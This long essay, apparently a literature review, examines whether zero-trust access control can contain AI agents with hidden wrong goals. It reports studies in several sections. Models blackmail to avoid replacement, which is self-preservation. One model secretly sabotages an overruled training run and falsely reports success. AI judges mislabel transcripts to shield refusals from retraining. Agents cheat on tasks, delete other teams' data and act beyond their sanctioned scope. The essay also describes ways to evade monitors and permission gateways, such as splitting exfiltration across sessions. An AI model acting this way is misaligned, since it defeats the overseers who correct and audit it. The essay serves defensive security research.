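Suppose the probability p that an agent is misaligned is 1% before its record is considered. If a misaligned agent had only a one in ten chance of keeping its record clean, a clean record lowers that probability to about 0.1%. If a misaligned agent was certain to keep its record clean because it was waiting for something worth taking, the probability stays at 1% however long the record gets. A contextual trust algorithm that treats good conduct as a reason for confidence would still trust that agent more each month.

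The argument applies to any decision procedure that uses only credentials, requests, history and environment. These inputs don't reveal a wrong goal while the agent behaves as a loyal one would, but a defender may still detect it by adding an input that varies with the goal. For example, when UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models for cheating, it uses an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions.

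Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) established a more general limit. It examined which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and halting it when it is about to break one. Whether a run of the program violates such a policy must depend on that run alone, not on other possible runs. Each violation must also occur at a definite point in the run, and nothing later can undo it. Computer scientists call these policies safety properties because each one forbids a specific bad event.

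"The agent never pays out more than $60,000" is a safety property. Any run that breaks this rule does so at a particular payment, which the gate can refuse. "The agent eventually pays every valid invoice" isn't a safety property, because the agent could always pay later, so the monitor can never declare a violation.

A run is the sequence of actions an agent takes. A loyal agent and a misaligned one may produce exactly the same run, so no rule that sorts runs into acceptable and unacceptable can separate the two. "The agent pays invoices only because the company owes them" is therefore not a policy about runs, and the company has to settle for a rule about actions, such as requiring a matching purchase order. Schneider's theorem doesn't undermine the case for limiting access, because a monitor can enforce spending caps and approved lists against any agent, provided every relevant action passes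 through it.

### The agent as an insider

Security staff are used to dealing with people who have valid access and the wrong aims, because some employees steal or spy. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) urge the US government to treat AI models in sensitive posts as insider risks too. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and they recommend such testing in the paper.

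Pistillo and colleagues reduce the official definitions of insider risk to two elements. An insider has authorised access and uses it in ways that can do damage, "wittingly or unwittingly". Neither element requires malice, so an agency can apply the definition to a model without settling whether a model has intentions. They conclude that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. One of their human examples is Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who used his authorised access to pass secrets to a foreign power and hid it for decades.

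Models already have this kind of access. Some run on the US military's classified networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used the military's AI platform, GenAI.mil. Yet most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that watch for human insiders may not cover software.

But "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far, and most of the differences make the agent harder to contain. A clerk who steals risks her job, her freedom and her coworkers' respect, none of which an agent has to lose. Its operator can threaten to replace it, but in experiments Anthropic published in 2025, that threat was part of what led models to blackmail.

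Agents also work faster than people. A clerk who needs five minutes per payment would take 25 hours to make 300 payments, while an agent that needs two seconds per payment would take ten minutes. A manager who reviews the payments at the end of an eight-hour day would catch the clerk after at most 96 payments, but wouldn't catch the agent until it had made all 300.

The least familiar difference is that many agents may share one flaw. Suppose a company has 50 clerks, each with an independent 1% chance of being dishonest. The chance that at least one is dishonest is about 40%, but the chance that all 50 are is negligible. Now suppose the company has 50 agents running on one model, and the model has a 1% chance of having a wrong goal. There is now a 1% chance that all 50 agents have the wrong goal, and a 99% chance that none do.

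The expected number of bad principals is 0.5 in both cases, but the cases differ for any control that relies on one principal to check another. If two clerks must approve each payment, the chance that both are dishonest is 1 in 10,000. With two copies of the model it is 1 in 100, so the second approval adds no protection. Real copies read different documents and their outputs vary from run to run, so the true figure should lie between these two.

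Using models from different developers should restore some independence, but it may not last if the agents read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The base rate calls for some caution because a third of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work when Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which is close to inviting them to cheat. That instruction less easily explains the spread between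 neighbours.

The company does have some advantages with an agent that it lacks with a clerk. It can test the agent in thousands of invented situations, keep everything it writes, and replace every copy overnight. Pistillo and colleagues build on these advantages by recommending adversarial tests designed for the agent's specific role, continuous monitoring, and controls that would still prevent harm if an agent got past the tests and monitoring.

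### Evidence that such agents exist

The best-known evidence that models will misuse legitimate access is now mostly of historical interest. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the experiments, in which Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's email and learned from it that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail at the same rate, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79%. The models did this without a stolen password, using only their ability to read email and send a message.

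Anthropic's researchers deliberately limited the models to a choice between failure and harm, and said that real deployments usually offer better options. They called a more extreme scenario, in which most models let an executive die, "extremely contrived".

The behaviour can also be trained away. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 gets a perfect score on the test. Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem largely to safety training that was almost entirely chat without tool use. In unfamiliar situations, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories do. They found that training a model on examples of an AI declining such temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but that including good reasons for declining in the examples reduced it to about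 3%.

A perfect score on an old test doesn't rule out new failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for them in newer models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company and objected to a planned training run, but the project lead overruled it. Gemini then discovered that the training program would load a file from a temporary folder without comparing it with the approved version, and it left a file of zeros there. The run finished normally but didn't make the intended change to the model, and Gemini reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the lead asked pointed questions.

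Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Ten of the other eleven models never acted covertly, although all of them sometimes blocked or changed the work and told the team. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be a test, so it might behave differently in a real job. Zero trust also partly addresses this case, since an integrity check on the loaded file would have stopped that particular sabotage.

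Zero trust architecture has no answer to the behaviour found in an experiment on AI judges, models that label other models' transcripts. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that developers would use transcripts with that label to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When told that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used this way instead, it gave the wrong label in 16.7%. The error rates for Claude Opus 4.8 were 74.4% and 3.3%, respectively. In some of the written reasoning, the judge acknowledged the refusal and then gave the false label to protect behaviour it approved of.

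A judge in this experiment could only return one of two labels, so nobody could have narrowed its permissions further, and it returned one of those labels.

The figures aren't a ranking of developers, because the researchers chose transcripts about subjects that Claude models tend to care about. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which committed sabotage in the other simulation, mislabelled only 1.1%. A model can evidently be dependable in one situation and subversive in another, which is a problem for anyone who has to approve it once for general use.

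Cheating on everyday tasks is closer to what the accounts-payable agent might do. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It reports how often agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this measure covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

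| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan presumably chose tasks that left room for cheating, so the accounts-payable agent running on the best model wouldn't necessarily cheat on 0.8% of its invoices. But the differences between models are too large to be noise, and every model in the table could present equally valid credentials.

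British tests from earlier in the year support the same conclusion. UK AISI counted a model as cheating if it left the permitted scope of a task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited, and it hadn't prompted any of the models to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated in tests of their hacking ability, and that when asked afterwards they called it wrong less than half the time. A gate that enforced the rules might have stopped some of them, so the result is better evidence about the models' dispositions than about the limits of access control.

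Reports from outside the laboratory are plentiful but unverified. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents from public posts, which a language model sorted into categories. The model rated 3.4% of the incidents severe. It labelled 237 as unauthorised access and 49 as misuse of credentials, so at least 92% carry neither label. This fits the critics' view that agents do damage with access they already have, but it also fits the rival view, because many of those agents probably had more access than they needed.

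These experiments and reports show that models with legitimate access sometimes act against their operators' wishes, and sometimes hide it. They are much weaker evidence for the kind of agent in the Bayesian calculation, which has the same wrong goal in every session and waits for a good opportunity. Most of the tests cover a single task, and the same model can behave well in one scenario and badly in the next. Nobody has shown such an agent at work in an accounts department, but a company would be unwise to assume that none exists.

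### Whether an agent that obeys policy can do harm

Someone who favours limiting access might reply that an agent which never breaks policy has done nothing wrong, and that a company which dislikes the result should write a better policy.

The reply would be correct if policies allowed only the sequences of actions that the operator would accept on reflection. A compliant agent could then do no harm that its operator would object to. But a policy can also allow sequences the operator would reject, such as one in which the agent pays $60,000 to approved suppliers for goods that never arrived. Similarly, an accountant can steal in amounts below her signing limit, because the limit doesn't define everything her employer wants.

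Companies could shrink this gap, but they can't expect to close it. Whether the operator would want a payment made depends on whether the goods arrived, whether the price was fair and whether anyone is lying, and the payment request may contain none of this information. Operators also discover some of their wishes only when an agent violates them.

In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and had quietly paid himself $35,000. In one run, it deleted the payment from a spreadsheet at his request. In another, it disobeyed his instructions and warned the investors. The same permissions on the same laptop allowed both actions, and both were wrong by the standard OpenAI has published for its models, which calls for the agent to refuse and take no further action.

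The experiment on AI judges best supports the reply. Lynch and colleagues rewrote the judges' instructions to say that a model which refuses, delays or questions an order counts as non-compliant, even if its reasons are ethical. Claude Mythos Preview's rate of false labels dropped from 85.6% to 6.7%, though 75.6% of calls produced no usable label, mostly because of deliberate refusals. But the researchers knew which loophole to close because they had read the judges' reasoning, where some judges said that an ethical refusal was really a form of compliance. A company that saw only the labels would have had no reason to think its rule needed rewriting.

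## The view that zero trust must also judge purpose and behaviour

Some security writers accept that a misaligned agent can pass the usual checks. They conclude that zero trust needs additional checks on what the agent is supposed to be doing, what it seems to be trying to do, or how it has behaved so far.

### Why a role is too coarse for an agent

Companies usually grant access by role, and a role often allows far more than one task needs. A script that prints payslips runs the same few queries every month, even if its account could read the whole payroll database. But often only an agent's own judgement keeps it from using the rest of the access its role allows.

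Suppose a supplier emails to ask when the company will pay invoice 123. The accounts-payable agent needs access to one supplier record to answer, and no authority to pay anyone. Its role still gives it access to 12,000 records and authority to make up to $1.5 million in payments that day.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes real agents exceeding their task in this way. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public open-source project and a campaign to manipulate a project's maintainer into giving approval. They didn't have to escape the sandbox to do this. Bhushan attributes this to the agents being able to do more than anyone had meant to authorise. Someone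 who favours limiting access may well be right that the institute should have restricted the agents' internet connection for a test, but a company often can't remove a tool so easily, because the agent needs it for other tasks.

The problem may be common. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* cites a survey in which more than two-thirds of organisations suspected that their agents had already accessed data beyond the intended scope. But those suspicions may be wrong, and a survey of this kind can't distinguish misaligned agents from badly configured ones.

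In a submission to NIST, Aegis Labs (2026) argues that engineers designed existing identity systems for people and service accounts, and that agents are a different class of actor that needs its own "intent-based access control". The case for extending zero trust doesn't have to go that far. The contextual trust algorithm that Rose and colleagues prefer already uses a principal's recent behaviour, and the check that Borchert and colleagues describe already asks whether a request fits the organisation's business process. On this reading, NIST's architecture already allows for checks on purpose and behaviour, and engineers have to work out what those checks should be.

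The newsletter article *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* proposes that an agent request permission from a "Trust Authority" before each action. This authority is a policy decision point with extra inputs, including the purpose of the task, the current stage of the business process and the sensitivity of the data. If it approves the request, it issues a short-lived grant for one operation, such as validating invoice 123. A separate program, the "Tool Executor", checks the grant and the request details and then performs the operation, so the agent never calls the sensitive system itself. An agent that delegates part of the job passes on a narrower grant that keeps the original purpose. Under this design, an invoice agent couldn't change a supplier's payment instructions unless the company had made that a step in the process.

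The purpose in this proposal is the one the agent ought to have, as given by the user or by the company's description of the process. The agent may have a different purpose.

### Three meanings of "intent"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from writers using "intent" to mean a purpose that a user declares, one that a program infers from an agent's words, or one that a pattern of actions reveals.

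A declared purpose is a statement of the agent's task, such as "pay these 40 approved invoices", that someone fixes before the agent starts. The policy engine can then compare each request with that statement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, another response to NIST, describes how to tie an agent's authority to a human's stated intent and reduce that authority each time an agent delegates.

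The person who declares an agent's purpose can lie about it or add a harmful instruction to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical malicious insider who tells an update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. A check against the declared purpose would approve the deletion, since the insider declared it. The agent could also falsify the purpose if the company let it write or revise the declaration, for instance when it hands work to a sub-agent. The agencies recommend cryptographic integrity checks on task definitions, which would detect later changes but not a definition that was dishonest from the start.

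An inferred purpose is a program's estimate of what the agent is trying to do, based on its plan, its written reasoning or its messages. If the accounts-payable agent writes that it will pay a disputed invoice because this clears its queue, a monitor can flag the payment before it goes through. The monitor can also compare what the agent writes with independent records of what it does. The agencies also recommend alerts when an agent's stated intentions and observed behaviour diverge.

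The most obvious risk is that the agent itself will falsify this evidence, because it writes the text. In Lynch and colleagues' experiments, a monitor that read the AI judges' reasoning could have caught some of the false labels, but one that relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's report to its project lead would have missed the sabotage.

A revealed purpose is one that someone infers from a pattern of actions. For example, an agent might pay disputed invoices twice as often in the last week of the month, when the company counts closed invoices. A defender can compare the pattern with the agent's past, with other agents doing the same job, or with later facts such as whether the goods arrived. Behavioural baselines, which model a principal's normal activity, use this kind of evidence. So does The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which proposes requiring a certificate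 of safe behaviour before an agent can act in sensitive settings.

A pattern of behaviour is harder to fake than a statement. To look honest in the payment records, an agent has to forgo some improper payments, delay them or spread them out. But it may delay them until it has a certificate, which records only its earlier behaviour. Loyal agents can also look suspicious when their work changes.

The three kinds of intent do different things to the policy engine's decision. With the declared purpose u and the text mₜ that the agent has written by step t, the extended decision is

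dₜ = D(c, rₜ, hₜ, eₜ, u, mₜ),

where c, rₜ, hₜ and eₜ are still the credentials, request, history and environment. A loyal agent and a misaligned one working on the same task have the same u. Adding u can shrink the set of requests that the engine allows, but the engine still can't tell the two agents apart while they make the same requests. A revealed purpose comes mostly from hₜ, which a contextual algorithm already had, although the company can enrich that history with facts about deliveries and prices. Only mₜ can differ between two agents whose requests and circumstances are identical, and the agent controls what it says.

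The input that could best expose an agent's hidden goal is also the easiest for the agent to manipulate. A declared purpose is more reliable if an honest person wrote it, but it has roughly the same effect as granting the agent fewer permissions.

### Anthropic's guide and its critics

The best-known attempt to adapt zero trust to agents is *Zero Trust for AI agents*, which Anthropic announced on 27 May 2026. The company starts from the critics' point that agents can misuse legitimate permissions, and responds with cryptographic identities, permissions scoped to each task, protection against poisoned memory, and security operations fast enough to keep up with automated attackers. Of these, task-scoped permissions do the most to restrain an agent whose own goals are wrong.

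The guide sorts its controls into three tiers by an organisation's maturity and risk tolerance. Anthropic's announcement names them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, although a summary by Sprinto, a vendor, calls the second tier "Enterprise". *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), by Pomerium, another vendor, describes them as the controls every deployment needs, those suited to large companies, and those reserved for the highest-stakes settings. The guide also sets out an eight-phase workflow that covers identity, access scoping, sandboxing, input and output controls, and safeguards for the agent's memory.

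Most of the threats Anthropic lists come from outsiders: prompt injection, tool poisoning, memory poisoning and supply chain attacks. Of the listed threats, abuse of identity and privilege most clearly includes an agent acting on its own initiative. The table sorts the guide's main controls by how they would affect each kind of threat.

| Control | Against an outside attacker | Against an agent with a wrong goal |
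|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic identity | Makes impersonation harder | Shows which agent acted |
| Short-lived credentials | Limit the use of a stolen key | Little, if the agent can obtain new ones |
| Input filters and memory isolation | Help keep planted instructions out | Nothing, if the goal came from training |
| Signed configurations | Expose tampering | Nothing, if nobody tampered |
| Sandboxes, tool allow-lists and parameter checks | Limit what a hijacked agent can do | Impose the same limit |
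| Human approval | Lets a person refuse an action | The same, if the person recognises the harm |
| Audit trails | Help investigators reconstruct the attack | Help them reconstruct the misuse |

None of these controls depends on knowing the agent's goal. The useful ones in the right-hand column limit the agent or give a person a chance to notice what it is doing. Despite its opening claim, the guide mostly strengthens the case for limiting access.

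*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* praises this baseline but argues that it leaves "execution authority" unresolved. Even when the agent and the tool are both approved, someone must still decide whether a particular use of the tool belongs to the current task. The article proposes grants for single operations to fill that gap.

Diffuser is harsher and calls the guide a commercial because it names no authors and cites no sources. The guide traces zero trust to Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis, then skips to NIST's 2020 publication. Diffuser objects that this omits Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who formalised least privilege in 1975, as well as the Jericho Forum, Kindervag and Google's redesign of its own network. The guide also says all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027. According to Diffuser, civilian agencies had initial objectives for 2024 and the Defense Department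 must complete 91 specified activities by 2027, but neither deadline requires a mature system.

These errors are embarrassing in a security guide, but they don't affect whether a sandbox works. Diffuser itself judges the security content competent. It also reports that Sean Connelly, who co-wrote NIST's zero trust architecture, recommended the guide for its support of "least agency".

Diffuser's doubt about the guide's "impossible, or just tedious" test is more relevant here. Sprinto explains that the reasoning behind the test is that an AI-assisted attacker pays little more for 10,000 attempts than for ten. Diffuser replies that attackers don't have unlimited money for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. That is a fair point about criminals, but a misaligned agent's operator pays for its tokens. Controls that only make an attack tedious are therefore probably even weaker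 against such an agent, unless the operator monitors the spending.

### What governments say about purpose

Official guidance in 2026 repeatedly mentions purpose but does not yet settle how a system should check it. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the joint guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and the other partners on 1 May. Besides the checks on task definitions and stated intentions, the agencies recommend using a second agent to validate new tasks against policy and lowering trust scores after unusual behaviour. They also advise operators to detect "goal drift" by comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved specification before it acts.

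That last recommendation is hard to follow when the agent's objective comes from its training. A monitor can compare the approved objective with the one written in the agent's instructions or plan, but not with one in the model's weights, unless the agent writes it down or acts on it.

NIST has been more tentative. Booth and colleagues asked how an organisation could make agents log both their actions and their intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. A tamper-proof log would prevent anyone from changing an agent's explanation afterwards, which would help investigators, but it would also preserve a false explanation.

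In NIST's August post, Fisher and Galluzzo mostly treat the identity problems that agents raise as old ones. But they warn that an agent with strictly limited authorization may still gain more by exploiting a vulnerability or finding forgotten credentials. They also don't think a company can solve the problem by asking a person to approve every step, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. They point to approved "flight plans", a more precise form of declared purpose in which a person agrees in advance to the actions an agent will take.

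The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of filings to a separate NIST inquiry, found a consensus that the agency's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation for agents but incomplete. Ericsson described agents as "new insiders". In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions ask for records that clearly distinguish what the human intended from what the agent did. Such records would help assign blame when an agent departs from its task, a more modest aim than predicting the departure.

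The US government comes closest to addressing misaligned agents directly in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say some practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. *Key Practices* defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it.

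Under this definition, an agent that pays a thief because of hidden text in an invoice is following an instruction, so the payment isn't primarily a control incident. If the agent makes an unauthorised payment without any such instruction, that can be a control incident. The agencies thus separate hijacked agents from agents that go wrong by themselves, without asking what an agent wanted. An investigator has to find out where the instruction came from, which may be difficult, but can look for the answer in documents and messages.

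Because implicit policies count too, an operator can call a payment for chairs that never arrived an incident even if no written rule forbade it. That helps after the event, but a policy engine can't enforce an unwritten rule in advance. To prevent incidents, the agencies rely on least privilege, clear instructions about the scope of the task, and controls built on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

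### Whether this is ordinary access control renamed

Diffuser argues that zero trust "didn't need a rewrite" for agents, and that least agency is just least privilege applied to something that can act by itself. OpenAI similarly tells security leaders that the underlying concepts should be familiar, but notes that engineers are extending many existing frameworks.

A small incident in Australia supports the objection. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. The Australian authorities presented the case as an example of goal misalignment. A check against the user's declared purpose would presumably have stopped the assistant from removing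 the other customer, but so would an ordinary rule that customers may change only their own bookings.

The objection is largely right about declared purpose. Engineers have long written access rules that depend on attributes of a request, and the task can be one more attribute. But declaring a purpose for each task changes who narrows the grant and how often. An administrator might review a role once a year, whereas a person who starts 20 tasks a day has to describe 20 purposes. This extra work is worthwhile when no fixed rule would be narrow enough. For example, an annual review could not determine which contracts an agent investigating late payments should open, because that depends on which supplier complained.

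The objection is much weaker against checks on inferred purpose, because traditional access control systems don't assess whether a requester's explanation of its plans is credible. That would be a new kind of check, and it attracts the opposite complaint.

### Whether it promises to read minds

Sceptics can point out that no program observes an agent's goal directly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may deceive strategically and may change their behaviour when they are being evaluated. A product marketed as verifying an agent's intent may only infer it from text that the agent wrote, possibly knowing that a monitor would read it.

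Defenders of the extension can reply that a guess may still be useful. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has a 1% chance of being misaligned, and that a monitor flags 60% of misaligned agents' plans and 2% of loyal agents' plans. By Bayes' rule, a flag raises the probability of misalignment to about 23%. That would justify holding a payment until a person has looked at it, but not concluding that the agent is disloyal. The result depends heavily on the agent's candour. If a misaligned agent learns to write plans that trigger the monitor no more often than a loyal agent's do, a flag leaves the probability at 1%.

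A company can make lying harder by asking for reasons that it can test. It could require the agent to justify each payment request by citing a purchase order and a delivery, and a program could check both against records that the agent can't edit. An agent that wanted to pay for chairs that never arrived would have to invent a delivery, and the program would find no match in the warehouse's records. No database could be used to disprove a reason like "maintaining good relations with the supplier", so the company would do better to refuse such reasons for payments.

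## How much harm fits within permissions cut to the task

When a person declares an agent's task before it starts, the company can limit the agent's permissions to what the task requires. The agent can still do some harm with those permissions, because an agent that pays invoices, for example, must be able to send money. In 2026, several researchers tried to measure how much harm remains possible. Most of their experiments used hijacked agents, but the results also apply to misaligned agents wherever the defence works by restricting actions.

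Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, estimated how much cutting permissions to the task reduces exposure. The threat model explicitly included a misaligned agent. The test used an invented company with six departments and 600 tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Exposure was weighted so that riskier permissions counted for more. Limiting an agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted the permissions it needed raised the figure to 84.4%.

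That is a large gain, but the measure also counts permissions removed by mistake as improvements. At the main setting, the small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should do this in fewer than 10%, and no setting met that standard.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the right permissions also depend on how the agent does the job. An agent that has to tell a supplier when the company will pay could look up one record or export the whole table. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a less privileged one would have been enough. If a company lets the agent pick the plan and then grants whatever permissions the plan needs, a misaligned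 agent can pick the plan that needs the most.

### Scope, budgets, intent and banned combinations

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) assumes that an attacker has taken over the model completely and works out what a gateway outside the model can still prevent. The attacker can't alter the policy, the gateway or the logs. For each session, the gateway holds a signed record of what the agent may do, and it checks every proposed action against that record and what the agent has already done.

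The record starts with a scope, which lists the permitted resources R, action types A and classes of data D, and the banned combinations of actions X. When one agent passes work to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The second agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, and it inherits every ban from either.

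Six budgets limit how far agents may delegate, how much total damage they could do, how many irreversible actions they take, how sensitive the data is, how far they work across different domains, and how much computing they use. An agent with a budget of two transfers can't make a third, even if the scope permits transfers.

In Muruaga's design, the declared intent contains a sentence describing the task, lists of the resources and action types the task involves, and a list of resources that are off limits. The gateway checks requests against the lists, so it enforces only the parts of the description that someone has translated into list entries. The agent can't edit the declared intent during the session.

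The ban on combinations is the most original part. A company can allow an agent to read confidential documents and to email outsiders, but not to do both in one session. The gateway refuses whichever action comes second. The company can also ban longer sequences, such as reading a document, copying it to another file and then sending that file to a colleague. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which an agent that reads a confidential quarterly report to summarise it cannot email outsiders for the rest of the session.

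Companies have long used rules of this kind for people. A clerk who can add a new supplier often can't approve payments to it.

### Two theorems and their conditions

Muruaga proves two results about this design. The first, Blast Radius Monotonicity, concerns delegation. Number the principals in a chain p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, starting with the person who sets the task. Give each resource r a damage score b(r) between 0 and 1. If principal pᵢ has a damage ceiling βᵢ, of which the chain has already spent cᵢ, the resources it can still reach are

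B(pᵢ) = { r ∈ R(pᵢ) : b(r) ≤ βᵢ − cᵢ }.

The theorem is that B(pᵢ) ⊆ B(pᵢ₋₁) at every step down the chain. It holds if scopes only narrow, ceilings never rise, each agent inherits what the agents above it have spent, and everyone uses the same damage scores. Under these conditions, each agent has no resources that the agent above it lacks and no more budget left, so the agent above could have reached anything it can reach.

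In Muruaga's illustrative scores, sending an external email scores 0.78 and a customer's personal record scores 0.72. Each delegation cuts the ceiling by 30% by default. If the first agent has a ceiling of 1, its sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.7, which is too low for either.

The theorem is useful when the sub-agent is the problem. If the first agent is misaligned and does the work itself, the theorem doesn't restrict it any further than its original grant does.

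The second result, Composition Soundness, concerns the banned combinations. Suppose the company lists the outcomes it wants to prevent and, for each one, bans a pair of action types that the outcome requires. Then no sequence of actions that the gateway allows can produce a listed outcome, because the gateway would refuse the second action in the pair.

The gateway must also consider requests one at a time, because otherwise two sub-agents could complete a banned pair by each making one of the two requests at the same moment. The list of bans must stay fixed during the session.

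The proof makes no assumption about the agent's goal, so the guarantee covers misaligned agents as well as hijacked ones. The weak point is the list of banned pairs, which Muruaga tested on InjecAgent, a public benchmark in which hidden instructions tell an agent to steal data or do direct harm. The full list cut the success rate for data theft from 100% to 0%, but removing a single pair raised it to 39.9%.

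The bans were much less effective against direct harm, where 60.4% of attacks survived even with the full list. These attacks needed only one action, which the scope permitted, so there was no pair of actions to ban.

Labels can also be wrong. On another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the test's classifier had labelled two kinds of data-export tool as ordinary writing. An agent trying to get around its permissions could search for mistakes like this.

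### Inserting the attack by hand

Most security tests of agents don't separate whether the model falls for an attack from whether the permissions stop the attack if it does. Muruaga tested the permissions alone using AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the data. Muruaga let the model make its first legitimate tool call, then inserted the attacker's call directly, regardless of what the model would have chosen. The test covered 609 task-attack pairs.

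| Kind of attack | Success with no defence | Success with Muruaga's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The undefended rates are below 100% because an inserted call sometimes ran without achieving the attacker's goal, for instance when the agent hadn't yet retrieved the data to steal.

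Banned combinations provided most of the protection against leaks and theft, while the declared intent provided most of it against destruction and manipulation. Eighteen attacks succeeded. Four did so because nobody had banned reading followed by deleting, a gap that is easy to fix. The other 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task. Twelve created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled payment.

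These 14 cases are few, but they are the ones most like the problem in the accounts department. Paying for chairs is the same type of action whether or not the chairs arrived. Muruaga accepts this limit and says the design is not meant to stop a compromised agent from choosing badly among actions that fit both its scope and its declared intent.

### What one inserted call can't show about an agent that plans

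Because the call is inserted, the result doesn't depend on whether the model can resist a trick, which makes this better evidence about misaligned agents than most hijacking tests. But the inserted call is the only hostile act in the run, and the model tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, then carries on with the user's task.

The 18 attacks that survived are 3.0% of the 609 runs, but that figure averages over attacks that Muruaga's checks always stop and attacks that they often miss. In the office setting, 12 of the 40 attempts to create a calendar event succeeded. A misaligned agent that understood the policy would choose its attack and wait for a session whose declared task covered that kind of action. Muruaga says the method isn't a universal worst case and leaves out adversaries who mix harmful calls with legitimate ones or learn from refusals.

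Muruaga also designed more adaptive attacks, and the system blocked 23 of the 24 variants. The remaining variant read the data in one session and sent it in another. The gateway allowed both steps because it starts each session with an empty history.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes a longer version, in which an agent lists files in its first session, reads a configuration file in the second, summarises credentials in the third and sends a "report" to an outside address in the fourth. The agent needs somewhere to keep information between sessions, but a shared file or a database row is enough. The accounts-payable agent might use the notes field on a supplier's record.

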